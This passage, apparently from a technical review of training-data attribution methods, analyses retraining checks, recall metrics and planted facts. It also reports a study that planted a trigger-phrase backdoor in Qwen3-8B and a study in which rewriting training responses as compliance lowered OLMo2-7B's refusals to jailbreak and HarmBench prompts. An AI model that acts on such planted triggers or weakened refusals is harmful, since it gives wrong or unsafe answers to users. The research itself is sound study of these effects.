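The anti-documents are meant to catch methods that respond to a shared topic, but they can't do this well under Recall@10. Suppose a method ranks everything about Port Velmora at the top in random order. The article, its paraphrase and its anti-document would take the first three places, and the method would get full credit without telling them apart. Li and colleagues do not report how often anti-documents ranked above the articles they came from, which would directly measure how well a method distinguishes them.

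Recall@1 is more demanding, because an anti-document in first place causes a failure. ScoringModel was trained to treat anti-documents as wrong answers, which should help here, but on plain questions for Llama-3.2-3B it scored 40.5 percent and SBERT scored 45.2 percent. ScoringModel did better than SBERT on other models, including TinyLlama (60.0 versus 57.0 percent). These figures may not describe the same version of ScoringModel as the main results. On disguised questions for Qwen2.5-7B, its recall rises from 14.4 percent in the top five to 50.8 percent in the top ten, an implausibly large jump for a single ranking.

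Counting any acceptable version as correct also hides the most interesting result, which is whether a method can find a source that shares no distinctive words with the question. The paraphrase is likely to keep the article's invented names, but the retro-generated document is supposed to avoid them. A method could therefore miss every retro-generated document and still score 100 percent. Scoring each version separately would show whether it does.

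Some retro-generated documents may not be sources. Under the instructions, each answer had to appear once in an article on another subject, without the question. A beekeeping article with a thank-you to "I. Tarnquist" in a footnote contains the answer but not the fact that she designed a lighthouse.

### From near copy to shared topic

FakeWiki rewords its questions in several ways, but doesn't order the versions by how close they are to the original wording. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on the Pile, a large text collection, and chose three training passages. For each passage, GPT-4 helped produce four texts of decreasing similarity to it. The researchers used each text as a query and found the rank of the original passage among about 320,000.

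Their attribution method adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that shares out a total by averaging what each player adds to every possible group of other players. Here the players are the documents in a training batch and the total is the reduction in the query's loss at that step. If the step is small, the share of document d at step t is approximately

ηₜ ∇L(q)ᵀ ∇L(d)

where ηₜ is the learning rate. Adding this up over the steps that used d gives the same score as the idealised form of TracIn. A second-order version also takes account of the other documents in the batch, so near-identical documents share the credit.

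These are the average ranks of the original passages, where 1 is best:

| Query | Shapley, second order | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the passage itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavier paraphrase | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Similar topic | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

BM25 handled heavy rewording best. One passage describes a Malaysian band, and even its heavier paraphrase keeps the names of the band, its members and its songs. With only three passages, the average rank of 32 may reflect a single failure, since two passages ranked first and one ranked 94th would also produce it.

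BM25 fell behind only on texts with a similar topic, and those texts no longer state the facts in the passage. The text for the band passage, for example, is a story about a violinist who discovers jazz. Wang and colleagues conclude that a passage can contribute substantially to text that doesn't resemble it, and that its owner may deserve payment. A rank of 142 out of 320,000 is high, but there is no known right answer to compare it with.

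The texts also share a structure as well as a topic. For a news passage about Barack Obama's election victory, the similar-topic text is about the 2015 Supreme Court ruling on same-sex marriage. Like the original, it opens on the morning after, quotes newspaper headlines and then describes tears of joy. Kim and colleagues' results on answer formats suggest that gradients can respond strongly to form, so this shared structure may partly explain the high rank.

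Some passages may also rank highly for almost any query, as training examples with very large gradients did in FTRACE. Queries on unrelated topics would show whether these three passages do. Wang and colleagues did not retrain GPT-2 without the passages, so the ranks remain estimates of influence. Their graded queries would be more informative with planted facts, because the researcher would know at which grade the query is no longer about the fact.

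### Models that name their own sources

Another approach is to train the model to cite a document along with its answer. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) created 100,000 short documents, each combining facts about two to four invented people. Every document had an identifier made from the first three letters of those people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They continued pretraining TinyLlama on these documents, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the documents and give the identifier with each answer. They tested it on questions about the other half.

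The model could rarely cite documents outside the fine-tuning half when the identifier appeared only at the start or end of each document. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that an identifier at the end becomes linked to the whole document, while a question supplies just one fact. Citation worked when the identifier followed every sentence, or when it appeared once at the end and the model recited the rest of the document before citing it.

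The model also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Repeating a fact in other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations. This result resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model can memorise a biography without linking its details to the person's name.

With identifiers after every sentence, the model's first citation was right for 47.3 percent of the questions it answered correctly. The surnames could have revealed part of the identifier, but the figure was still 39.8 percent with random eight-digit identifiers, so the model had learned real links between facts and documents. However, Khalifa and colleagues barely tested rewording, because each kind of fact had a fixed question template that the model had already learned from the fine-tuning questions.

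In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach on more varied text, using document titles as identifiers. Their collection included Wikipedia pages, web pages, scientific papers and RepliQA, a set of invented articles with questions. Placing the title after every fact, which had worked for Khalifa and colleagues, gave a citation precision of only 2.5 percent on RepliQA with a 7-billion-parameter model. Placing it at the end of the document gave 2.4 percent.

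Huang and colleagues then added generated questions and answers to the training text. Some named a document and asked about its contents, and others required an answer that cited several documents. Precision on RepliQA rose to 24.4 percent. In a further experiment on RepliQA alone, they gave the model different amounts of information and measured how often its first choice of title was correct:

| Information given | Title at the end | Title at the end, more passes | With generated questions and answers |
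|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the article | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| Question and correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| Question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

More passes through the same text taught the model to recognise whole articles but slightly reduced its accuracy on questions. A test that used only the original text would have shown a large improvement. Training on varied restatements of the facts helped the model cite articles in response to questions, but less than training on generated questions and answers, which also gave it practice in using the titles.

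The last two rows show that wrong or incomplete answers reduce accuracy, which fell by 12 points when the model had to find the source from its own answer instead of the correct one. This drop makes ScoringModel's nearly constant recall across nine models look more suspicious, although the two systems are very different.

A model can also guess the right article from its title. Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles by their similarity to each question and answer, and the correct title ranked 208th on average. The model cited correctly in 55.9 percent of cases where the correct title was among the most similar and in 40.0 percent where it was among the least similar, so guessing from the title explains only part of its success.

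A correct citation identifies a supporting document, but the model's answer may depend on other text. In the main experiment, the generated questions and answers added about seven times as much text as the original collection, and they restate many of its facts. If the researchers had removed an article but kept the questions generated from it, the model might have given the same answer and still cited the removed article.

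## How a retraining check is designed

In a retraining check, the researcher removes the documents that an attribution method identifies, trains the model again and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes removing one example and retraining as an idealised attribution method, whose result many methods that need less computation are designed to predict. Doing this for every document in a large training set would take too much computation. Planted facts make the check more practical because the researcher can teach them in a brief fine-tuning run.

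### The procedure

1. Plant the fact by mixing supporting documents in varied wording into the training set.
2. Train several models from the same starting model, each with its own random seed. The seed determines the order of the documents and every other random choice in training.
3. Measure the probability of the correct answer under every held-out wording, and set aside facts that the models have not learned.
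4. Choose how many documents to remove, then have the attribution method rank the training set.
5. Remove that number of documents from the top of the ranking.
6. Train again from the same starting model, with the same seeds and settings.
7. Measure the fact again under every wording and compare.

Step 6 requires new training runs, because the finished models already know the fact and would start with it if they were trained further on the remaining documents. Each new run also has to present those documents in the same order as the original run with that seed. Otherwise, part of the difference between the two runs would come from the new order. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) kept the order the same by deleting the chosen examples without reshuffling the rest.

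An attribution method ranks documents for one query at a time, so three wordings of a fact can produce three different rankings. One option is to trace the fact using one wording, then measure how removing the top-ranked documents changes the fact's probability under the others. If the probability falls only under the traced wording, the model probably learned a phrase from those documents instead of the fact.

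### A worked example

Suppose that ten documents, instead of four, state that Ilse Tarnquist designed the Port Velmora lighthouse. The attribution method names ten documents for removal. Eight of them are supporting documents, and the other two are the tide tables and a profile of another architect. These are the invented probabilities of "Tarnquist", which for simplicity are the same for every seed:

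| Query | All data | Without the ten named documents | Without any supporting document |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The architect behind Port Velmora's lighthouse has the surname" | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| "Who gave the Port Velmora lighthouse its shape?" | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| "Ships nearing Port Velmora steer by a tower from the drawing board of" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Mean log-probability | −0.28 | −1.29 | −4.14 |

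The last row is the fact's score. For a model trained on data D with seed s, and with W wordings, it is

S(D, s) = (1/W) Σ ln p(answer | wording)

where the sum runs over the wordings. If the answer has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of theirs. The effect of removing a set of documents R is the fall in this score, averaged over K seeds:

E(R) = (1/K) Σ [S(D, s) − S(D without R, s)]

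Removing the ten named documents has an effect of −0.28 + 1.29 = 1.01. Removing all ten supporting documents has an effect of −0.28 + 4.14 = 3.86. The method's selection therefore accounts for 1.01/3.86, or 26 percent, of the supporting documents' combined effect.

The method's Recall@N is 0.8, which looks much better. The two scores differ so much because the two supporting documents the method missed are enough to teach the model a good part of the fact.

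If the researcher had tested only the first wording, they would have seen the probability fall from 0.90 to 0.70 and the model still answer correctly. The effect under that wording is 0.25 out of a possible 3.81, or 7 percent, so the eight documents would have seemed almost irrelevant. Under the third wording, the effect is 44 percent of the possible maximum. One of the two missed documents may resemble the first query closely enough that the model still answers it correctly.

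### Removing one document or the whole group

If the researcher removes only the council minutes, the probabilities might fall to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.58. The effect is 0.02, because the other nine documents still contain the fact. Removing each of those nine alone might give similar results. The ten effects would then add up to about 0.2, yet removing all ten documents together has an effect of 3.86. The researcher could wrongly conclude from the single removals that the model had learned the fact somewhere else.

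The effect of removing a document depends on which others remain. In the worked example, removing the first eight supporting documents lowers the score by 1.01, and removing the last two lowers it by another 2.85. Most attribution methods can't represent this because, as Bae and colleagues note, they score a group by adding up its members' scores.

The linear datamodeling score is a common way to test such sums. The researcher trains models on many random subsets of the data and checks whether the summed attribution scores predict which subsets give the best results on a query. Li, Le and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of a dataset. This works for general text but would be a poor test for the Port Velmora fact. A random half leaves out all ten supporting documents only about once in 1,000 draws and keeps two or fewer about 5 percent of the time. Nearly all the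 models would have seen the fact several times, so the experiment would provide little evidence about what happens when its sources are removed. Removing the top-ranked documents tests this directly.

### Controls

If the number of passes through the data stays fixed, removing documents also reduces the number of parameter updates, which alone could lower the probability of the answer. Li, Le and colleagues point out this problem in their test of group removal. They trained GPT-2 small on 232,585 blocks of Wikipedia text and ranked the blocks with LoRIF, a gradient-based method that compresses each example's gradient to save storage. Removing the highest-ranked quarter of the blocks for a query raised the model's perplexity on that query by 13.1. Removing the lowest-ranked quarter shortened training just as much but lowered the perplexity by 4.2. The shorter training therefore can't explain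 the gap of 17.4 between the two, although it may have affected each figure. The test covered only ten queries, with three seeds each.

For a planted fact, the usual control is to remove the same number of documents at random. These should have about the same length and genre as the named documents. The researcher should draw several such sets from the 990 documents that don't support the fact. If supporting documents could also be drawn, nearly one in ten of these ten-document sets would contain at least one.

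Removing every supporting document gives the largest effect that the labelled sources can explain, so it sets the scale for judging the documents a method selects. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) included this control in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, in a test with a planted behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions. In 500 of them, a trigger phrase appeared in a harmful context with a wrong answer. In another 500, the trigger appeared in a harmless context with the right answer. The trained model gave the wrong answer to 80.9 percent of new questions with the trigger in the harmful context.

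This rate fell to 5.3 percent after they removed the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest, using the model's raw score for the answer. Removing the 500 harmful examples brought it to 5.0 percent, so removing TracIn's selection had nearly the full effect. About 80 of the examples it selected were not harmful, so about 80 harmful examples stayed in the training set, but they did not sustain the behaviour. In the Port Velmora example, by contrast, leaving two of the ten documents in the training set preserved much of the fact. A method's recall therefore doesn't predict how much of the full effect removing its selection will have.

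The starting model, which was never taught the fact, provides a lower reference point. Suppose it gives "Tarnquist" a probability of 0.001 under all three wordings, which is a score of −6.91. The model trained without any supporting document scores −4.14, so other documents must have raised the score by 2.77. They may have made her surname familiar or trained the model to answer such questions with a surname. The researcher may also have failed to label a document that states the fact. If a method names some of these documents, removing them might lower the probability further, even though a recall score counts them as mistakes.

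Testing unrelated facts shows whether the damage is specific. If the researcher also planted facts about other towns, and their average score falls by only 0.05 when the researcher removes the named documents, most of the 1.01 drop is specific to Port Velmora. If their average score falls by 0.9, the removal has mainly made the model worse at answering questions of this kind. Removing documents can also make unrelated facts more probable. In one case, deleting text about Warsaw made a model more likely to name Prague as the Czech capital.

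A researcher with 50 planted facts can retrain fewer times by removing the documents named for 25 of them at once and using the other 25 as the unrelated facts. The risk is that a document named for one fact also supports another.

Every method also needs the same removal budget, because removing more documents usually does more damage. The budget can count documents or tokens. Documents vary in length, so two methods that each remove ten documents could delete very different amounts of text. Reporting both counts shows this difference.

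Testing several removal budgets is better than testing one. Li, Le and colleagues compared LoRIF with LoGRA, the earlier method it builds on. Removing the top 128 blocks raised perplexity by 0.87 for LoRIF and 0.90 for LoGRA, a difference well within the uncertainty. Removing a quarter of the data raised it by 13.1 and 12.7, and the 95 percent interval for the difference just excluded zero. Yu and colleagues also used several increasing budgets in their retraining test on real facts.

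### Probability or accuracy

The choice of outcome can change the result as much as the choice of method. These are three ways to summarise the same worked example:

| Outcome | All data | Without the named documents | Without any supporting document | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | −0.28 | −1.29 | −4.14 | 26% |
| Mean probability | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 53% |
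| Wordings answered correctly | 3 of 3 | 1 or 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 33% or 67% |

Accuracy is an uncertain measure because it depends on the probabilities of competing answers. If "Tarnquist" has a probability of 0.30 on the second query, it is the model's answer only when no other name reaches 0.30, even though what the model has learned about Tarnquist is the same either way.

Log-probability gives a lot of weight to changes in the probability of unlikely answers. A fall from 0.02 to 0.001 counts as much as a fall from 1 to 0.05, although users would notice only the second. It is therefore sensitive to traces of a fact that the model no longer produces, which is useful for checking whether any source remains. It can also exaggerate effects with no practical importance. In the control with the starting model, the other documents' contribution of 2.77 corresponds to a rise in mean probability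 of less than 0.02.

For a single wording, probability and log-probability always rank removals in the same order, because one rises whenever the other does. Li, Zhao and colleagues make this point for any two measures that always rise together. Once averaged over several wordings, however, the two measures can rank removals differently. Suppose one removal leaves probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.10 under three wordings, and a second leaves 0.35 under each. The second does more damage by mean probability (0.35 against 0.37), but the first does more by mean log-probability (−1.29 against −1.05). Publishing the probability for each wording lets readers see why the rankings differ.

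Accuracy is easy to understand and works well across many facts, which is how Yu and colleagues used it. For a single fact with three wordings, however, it can take only four values, and it stops changing once the model gets every wording wrong. The experiment with the trigger phrase has the same limitation. The 80 or so harmful examples left in the data might have kept the probability of the wrong answer well above its normal level, but a success rate of about 5 percent does not measure that probability.

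### How many training runs

Two models trained on identical data with different seeds will give "Tarnquist" somewhat different probabilities. If the difference in score between paired runs varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the average over K seeds is 0.1/√K, or about 0.045 for five seeds. Removing the named documents has an effect of 1.01, more than twenty times the standard error, so five seeds are more than enough to detect it. The effect of removing the council minutes is only 0.02, less than half the standard error. Even with 100 seeds, the standard error would be 0.01 and this effect would be only just detectable.

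Li, Le and colleagues studied single removals on this scale. They took 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text and chose 50 at random before calculating any attribution scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 small once on all the sequences and once without each of the chosen sequences, which made 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs. Testing all 1,024 sequences the same way would have taken more than 51,000 runs.

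To limit randomness, all 51 runs within a seed used the same initial parameters, training order and batches of eight sequences. Removing a sequence shrank its batch to seven and left every other batch unchanged. The runs also did not use dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

The outcome was the loss on each of 487 other blocks of text, and the effect of a removal was the average rise in that loss over the 50 seeds. For each block, they ranked the 50 removals by measured effect and by attribution score, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones). The correlation, averaged over the blocks, was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA.

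A correlation of 0.40 means that the scores only loosely predict the effect of removing a single sequence, even in a favourable setting. Each sequence made up about a thousandth of the training data, which is an unusually large share. Li, Le and colleagues also averaged the attribution scores over all 50 fully trained models, while an attribution method usually has only one model to work with.

Some of the disagreement may come from noise left in the measured effects, which would lower the correlation even for a perfect method. Correlating the effects measured with seeds 1 to 25 with those measured with seeds 26 to 50 would show how much noise remains. The 95 percent interval for LoRIF, 0.38 to 0.41, doesn't include this source of error because it comes from resampling the 487 blocks of text, all of which share the same 50 removals and the same seeds.

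Yu and colleagues cite this kind of randomness as a reason to be wary of judging attribution methods by single removals. Removing groups of documents avoids most of the problem for planted facts, because the effects are much larger. However, more seeds cannot make up for too few facts. A thousand runs about one lighthouse would measure the effect for that lighthouse very precisely but would not show how well the method works on other facts.

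### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

A researcher can also change a document's weight in training or the claims it contains. These interventions measure different effects, so their results can differ even when every measurement is exact.

Li, Zhao and colleagues compared deletion with reweighting using a linear classifier, which is simple enough to calculate both effects precisely. They trained it on 20,000 pictures of clothing. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 1,000 training pictures by the effect of removing them, then by the effect of giving them extra weight. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. Tau was 0.980 with the smallest extra weight. With a weight 10,000 times larger, it was 0.771, and only 59 percent of the top 50 pictures in one ranking were also in the top 50 of the other. A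 retraining check depends on the top of the ranking, because the researcher removes those documents.

They repeated the comparison with a small neural network trained on photographs, and tau was close to zero at both weights they report. This result is harder to interpret because two unrelated rankings should agree about half the time on whether an example helps or harms, but these agreed on only 5 and 11 percent of examples. One likely explanation is that the network had not finished learning. Further training would then change the loss in the same direction whether an example had been removed or given more weight, and this shared change could hide the differences between examples. A run that continues training without altering any example would measure the shared change.

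For a fact the model knows well, deleting the supporting documents can change the score much more than giving them extra weight. The Port Velmora score is −0.28 with all the data and cannot rise above 0, so extra weight can improve it by at most 0.28. Removing the documents lowers it by 3.86. An influence function predicts the effect of a very small change in weight, so it may predict that effect correctly and still do badly in a deletion test.

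Rewriting departs further from what influence functions estimate. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared all three interventions on the same training examples. They used 64,000 instructions with responses and studied how often a model declines to answer questions that have no known answer. For each of four models, they used EK-FAC to find the 1,600 examples predicted to encourage this behaviour most and the 1,600 predicted to discourage it most. They then deleted each group, doubled its weight, or replaced its responses with ones that either declined to answer or agreed to comply. Every run started from the same base model and kept the same data order, and they used random sets of examples as controls.

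Deleting and doubling had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Larger groups of up to 3,200 examples did not produce a clearer pattern. Replacing responses worked much better. These are the shares of unanswerable questions that the models declined after the researchers replaced 1,600 responses with refusals:

| Model | No change | Random examples | Examples predicted to encourage declining | Examples predicted to discourage it |
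|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The influence scores clearly identified useful examples to rewrite, since rewriting random examples had much less effect. But this doesn't show that the models had depended on the original responses. In three of the four models, the largest gains came from rewriting examples that had been predicted to work against the behaviour, and those examples had the most room for change. Luo and colleagues also caution that rewriting is not a larger version of the reweighting that an influence function describes.

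Deleting the 1,600 examples may have had a weak effect for the same reason that removing the council minutes did. Those examples were 2.5 percent of the data, and other examples probably taught the models to decline too. Deleting every example of a refusal would show how large the effect could have been.

In a further experiment on refusing harmful requests, the random control was essential. Luo and colleagues replaced 1,600 responses with promises to comply and tested OLMo2-7B on prompts designed to get around its safety training. Its refusal score fell from 0.792 to 0.334 when they rewrote the examples predicted to encourage refusal, but it also fell to 0.346 when they rewrote random ones. Nearly all of the effect on this test therefore came from the new text rather than from the choice of examples. The choice mattered more on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, where the score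 fell from 0.841 to 0.416 with the predicted examples and to 0.631 with random ones.

A rewrite that names a different architect would have the same problem in the Port Velmora test. If eight documents credit Lind with the lighthouse and two credit Tarnquist, the probability of "Tarnquist" will fall partly because the model has learned a competing answer. The result measures how easily new text can change the answer, which is useful for correcting a model or guarding against tampering.

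A neutral rewrite is closer to deletion. The researcher removes the statement about the lighthouse from Tarnquist's obituary and leaves the rest, including her name and the date of her death. The number of documents stays the same, and so does the number of training updates if the batches don't change. If neutral rewrites of all ten supporting documents lower the score as much as deleting them does, the effect came from the statements about the lighthouse. If the score falls much less, the documents also raised it in other ways, for example by exposing the model to the surname more often.

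## What removal and added-training experiments have found

At least three groups have run retraining checks on the real facts in FTRACE-TREX. In all three experiments, removing the examples chosen by at least one gradient-based method hurt the model more than removing those chosen by BM25, even though BM25 is far better at finding examples that state the fact.

### Removing the labelled examples

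The original experiment, in *TRAK* (2023), used mT5-small, which has 300 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on the whole benchmark and picked 50 facts that it answered incorrectly before fine-tuning and correctly after it. They then made three reduced training sets. One left out the 500 examples that TRAK ranked highest for each fact, one left out BM25's top 500, and one left out every example labelled as supporting any of the 50 facts. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on each reduced set and averaged the results over eight models.

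| Examples left out | Number | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's selection | 17,914 | 34 points |
| BM25's selection | 18,146 | 10 points |
| All labelled supporting examples | 10,780 | 12 points |

TRAK and BM25 each made 50 × 500 = 25,000 choices, but the same example can rank highly for several facts.

Models trained without any of the examples that the benchmark labels as supporting the 50 facts still got 88 percent of the facts right. Removing the examples TRAK selected lowered accuracy far more than removing those BM25 selected. BM25's set was slightly larger, so the number of examples removed can't explain the difference. *TRAK* concludes that its method's poor retrieval score comes from a flaw in the benchmark, not in the method.

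### The same test with equal budgets

Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in October 2026, again with mT5-small. They drew 50 facts from those that the model got wrong before fine-tuning but right both halfway through and at the end. Together, these facts had 11,522 labelled supporting examples. So that every method removed the same number of examples, they went through the facts in turn, removing the next-ranked example for each, until they had removed 2,000, 5,000 or 11,522 in total.

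They then fine-tuned the pretrained model again for the usual 60,000 steps, so removing examples did not shorten training. They used eight seeds for the gradient-based methods but only one to three for BM25 and the labelled examples. As a control, they also retrained on the full data with the same eight seeds. The control models answered 86 percent of the 50 facts on average, and the table shows how many percentage points lower the result was after each removal. The last two columns are for the largest budget.

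| Ranking used for removal | 2,000 removed | 5,000 removed | 11,522 removed | Share of a fact's labelled examples removed | Loss on other facts of the same relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, as published | 9 | 10 | 8 | 13% | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 13 | 28 | 40 | 24% | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 13 | 25 | 30 | 17% | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 18 | 28 | 44 | 27% | 15.3 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds, top ten tokens | 20 | 32 | 46 | 28% | 13.9 |
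| Gradient product, as published | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8% | 3.1 |
| Gradient product, log-odds | 8 | 22 | 22 | 17% | 8.4 |
| BM25 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 76% | 2.4 |
| Labelled examples | 4 | 4 | 9 | 100% | 1.1 |

Removing every labelled example again had little effect. Log-odds gradients, which keep the signal from tokens the model predicts confidently, improved all three gradient-based methods at every budget, especially TRAK. Removing the 11,522 examples selected by TRAK as published did no more damage than removing 2,000, but with log-odds gradients the damage kept growing.

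Removing the selection of TRAK as published did 5 or 6 points more damage than removing BM25's at the two smaller budgets, but less at the largest, at 8 points against 15. The standard errors there are 2 and 5 points, so BM25's lead may be chance. But the 24-point advantage that TRAK had in 2023 did not reappear at any budget. Yu and colleagues had changed several parts of the protocol:

- They calculated TRAK's scores from one model. The original test averaged over ten, each trained on a random subset of the data.
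- They removed at most 11,522 examples, about two-thirds as many as TRAK's selection in 2023.
- They measured losses against retrained control models. The 2023 test assumed that a model retrained on all the data would answer every one of the 50 facts.
- They calculated gradients only for the answer itself, leaving out the markers around it.
- They chose facts that the model had learned early, which may be harder to dislodge.

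The size of the 2023 results depends heavily on the baseline. If retraining alone also lowered those models' scores by 14 points, then removing TRAK's selection lowered them by about 20 more, and removing BM25's selection or the labelled examples had no further effect. But subtracting those 14 points can't explain why TRAK's large lead disappeared, because it lowers TRAK's and BM25's figures equally.

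The number of models is a more likely explanation. In a test on photographs of two kinds of object, *TRAK* reports a linear datamodeling score of 0.096 with one model and about 0.5 with a hundred. Using a single model may also make TRAK's weighting by 1 − p̄ harmful, because this weight is close to zero for any example the model has learned well. In an ensemble trained on random subsets, some models never saw the example and predict it less confidently, so the example keeps more weight. On the photographs, leaving out the weight lowered the score from 0.499 to 0.391. On FTRACE-TREX with one model, leaving it out raised the damage from 8 points to 40. Running the ten-model version on FTRACE-TREX with and without the weight would test this explanation.

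All of these results come from 50 facts, so each fact counts for two percentage points of accuracy. The standard errors cover differences between training runs but not the choice of facts, so a different 50 facts could give noticeably different results.

Jiao and colleagues ran a smaller version of the test in 2025 on their set of 6,708 FTRACE-TREX examples. They removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest and retrained three models. These are the shares of facts that the models still answered correctly:

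| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 49.3% | 35.7% | 39.3% |
| Representation similarity | 57.3% | 35.7% | 40.0% |
| LESS | 36.7% | 30.4% | 29.3% |

Removing the examples that LESS chose did the most damage to every model. This was true even for the largest model, where LESS found almost none of the examples labelled as sources, with a Recall@50 of 0.036 compared with 0.866 for BM25. The test has no control retrained on the full data, so it shows which selection did more damage but not how much damage each one did.

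### Why the labelled examples matter so little

In the test by Yu and colleagues, models trained without any labelled example still got about 77 percent of the 50 facts right.

The model may have already learned the facts in pretraining. It got all 50 wrong before fine-tuning, but this shows only that it ranked another answer above the right one. If the right answer was a close second, fine-tuning on thousands of similar questions about other people and places could have been enough to move it to first. Akyürek and colleagues required the right answer to be missing from the model's top three guesses, which would exclude some of these cases. Measuring the probability of each answer before fine-tuning would show how many remain.

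Sindlinger and colleagues trained models from scratch on Wikipedia and removed nearly every sentence that seemed to state the 660 facts they tested. The models still learned about 400 of those facts, so earlier pretraining can't fully explain results of this kind.

The model could also have learned the facts from unlabelled examples. *TRAK* describes two sentences, one saying that the largest pyramid is in Giza and the other that Giza is in Egypt. A model that learns both can name the country with the largest pyramid, but the benchmark labels neither sentence as a source. The annotations may also contain mistakes, though *TRAK* argues that these alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap between its selection and the labelled examples.

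BM25's results provide a rough check for missing labels. BM25 left out about a quarter of each fact's labelled examples and selected unlabelled ones with similar words instead. If many of those unlabelled examples stated the fact, removing BM25's selection could cause a larger drop than removing the labelled set. The drop was larger, 15 points against 9, but with three seeds each, the difference is about one standard error.

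The remaining explanation is that the model learned a pattern of answering. In another example from *TRAK*, a model might call a person from Korea "Korean" after reading that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian. The Bulgarian sentence doesn't mention Korea, but the model can learn from it that the answer should be a nationality.

The best evidence that the gradient-based methods picked many examples that help with a whole relation comes from facts that nobody was trying to remove. Yu and colleagues tested 5,797 other facts that share a relation, such as place of birth, with at least one of the 50 target facts. Removing the examples selected with log-odds lowered accuracy on these other facts by 8 to 15 points, compared with 2.4 points for BM25's selection and 1.1 for the labelled examples. On another 2,590 facts about unrelated relations, no removal changed accuracy by more than 4 points.

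This general damage accounts for only part of the loss. For TRAK with log-odds, it makes up 12 of the 40 points lost, and the other 28 are specific to the 50 facts. The same calculation gives a fact-specific loss of 29 points for EK-FAC with log-odds, 13 for BM25 and 8 for the labelled examples.

The subtraction can remove too much or too little. Some of the removed examples may have stated the other facts directly, so part of the damage to those facts may be ordinary loss of evidence. A pattern can also be narrower than a relation. If a method removes hundreds of examples whose answer is "BBC", the model's answer to a question about a BBC presenter will get worse by more than its answer about someone who works for Reuters, even if none of the removed examples mentions the presenter. Comparing each fact with others that share both its relation and its answer would reveal this.

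All three explanations could be true at once, and the labelled examples may be more useful than they look, because a model that has both them and other evidence may need only one of the two. Removing the labelled examples together with EK-FAC's selection would test this. If removing both groups caused a much larger loss than the sum of the losses from removing each alone, each group must have been making up for the absence of the other.

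Planting an invented fact rules out pretraining as an explanation, but not answer patterns. It also makes unlabelled evidence a much less likely explanation, because the researcher wrote or checked every document about the fact.

### Replacing true answers with false ones

Jiao and colleagues built their corrupted-fact task to make word matching less useful. They took true statements about 20 entities, such as Italy, Microsoft and the piano, and held back a tenth of the statements for testing. In half the remaining statements about each entity, they replaced the true answer with a particular wrong one. For example, they might replace Italy with Canada in a statement about where caciocavallo cheese was created. They also added 3,000 irrelevant facts, which brought the training set to 5,473 examples.

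The researchers then looked for the same substitution in the models' answers to the held-back questions. One question asks where Pietro Ferrero died, and a model that answers "Canada" has carried the false pattern over from other facts. After training on the altered statements, Pythia-1B gave such answers to 9 percent of the questions, Llama-3.2-1B to 14 percent and Llama-3.1-8B to 44 percent. Models that had not trained on those statements did so for about 1 to 2 percent.

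The attribution test used only questions on which the model gave the substituted answer in all five runs. The researchers removed the ten examples per entity that each method ranked highest, then retrained the model. The table shows Recall@50, followed by the share of questions that still got the false answer (lower is better).

| Method | Pythia-1B, recall | False answers left | Llama-3.2-1B, recall | False answers left | Llama-3.1-8B, recall | False answers left |
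|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 17.9% | 0.236 | 22.2% | 0.313 | 27.3% |
| Representation similarity | 0.376 | 13.3% | 0.552 | 28.3% | 0.625 | 20.2% |
| Gradient product | 0.466 | 17.0% | 0.465 | 24.1% | 0.226 | 32.5% |
| Cosine between gradients | 0.493 | 12.7% | 0.584 | 10.2% | 0.626 | 1.0% |
| LESS | 0.500 | 12.4% | 0.573 | 14.8% | 0.491 | 23.0% |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 15.5% | 0.485 | 14.8% | not run | not run |

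In the retraining test, the best gradient-based method beat both BM25 and representation similarity on every model. However, the plain gradient product, which is also a gradient-based method, did worse than BM25 on both Llama models.

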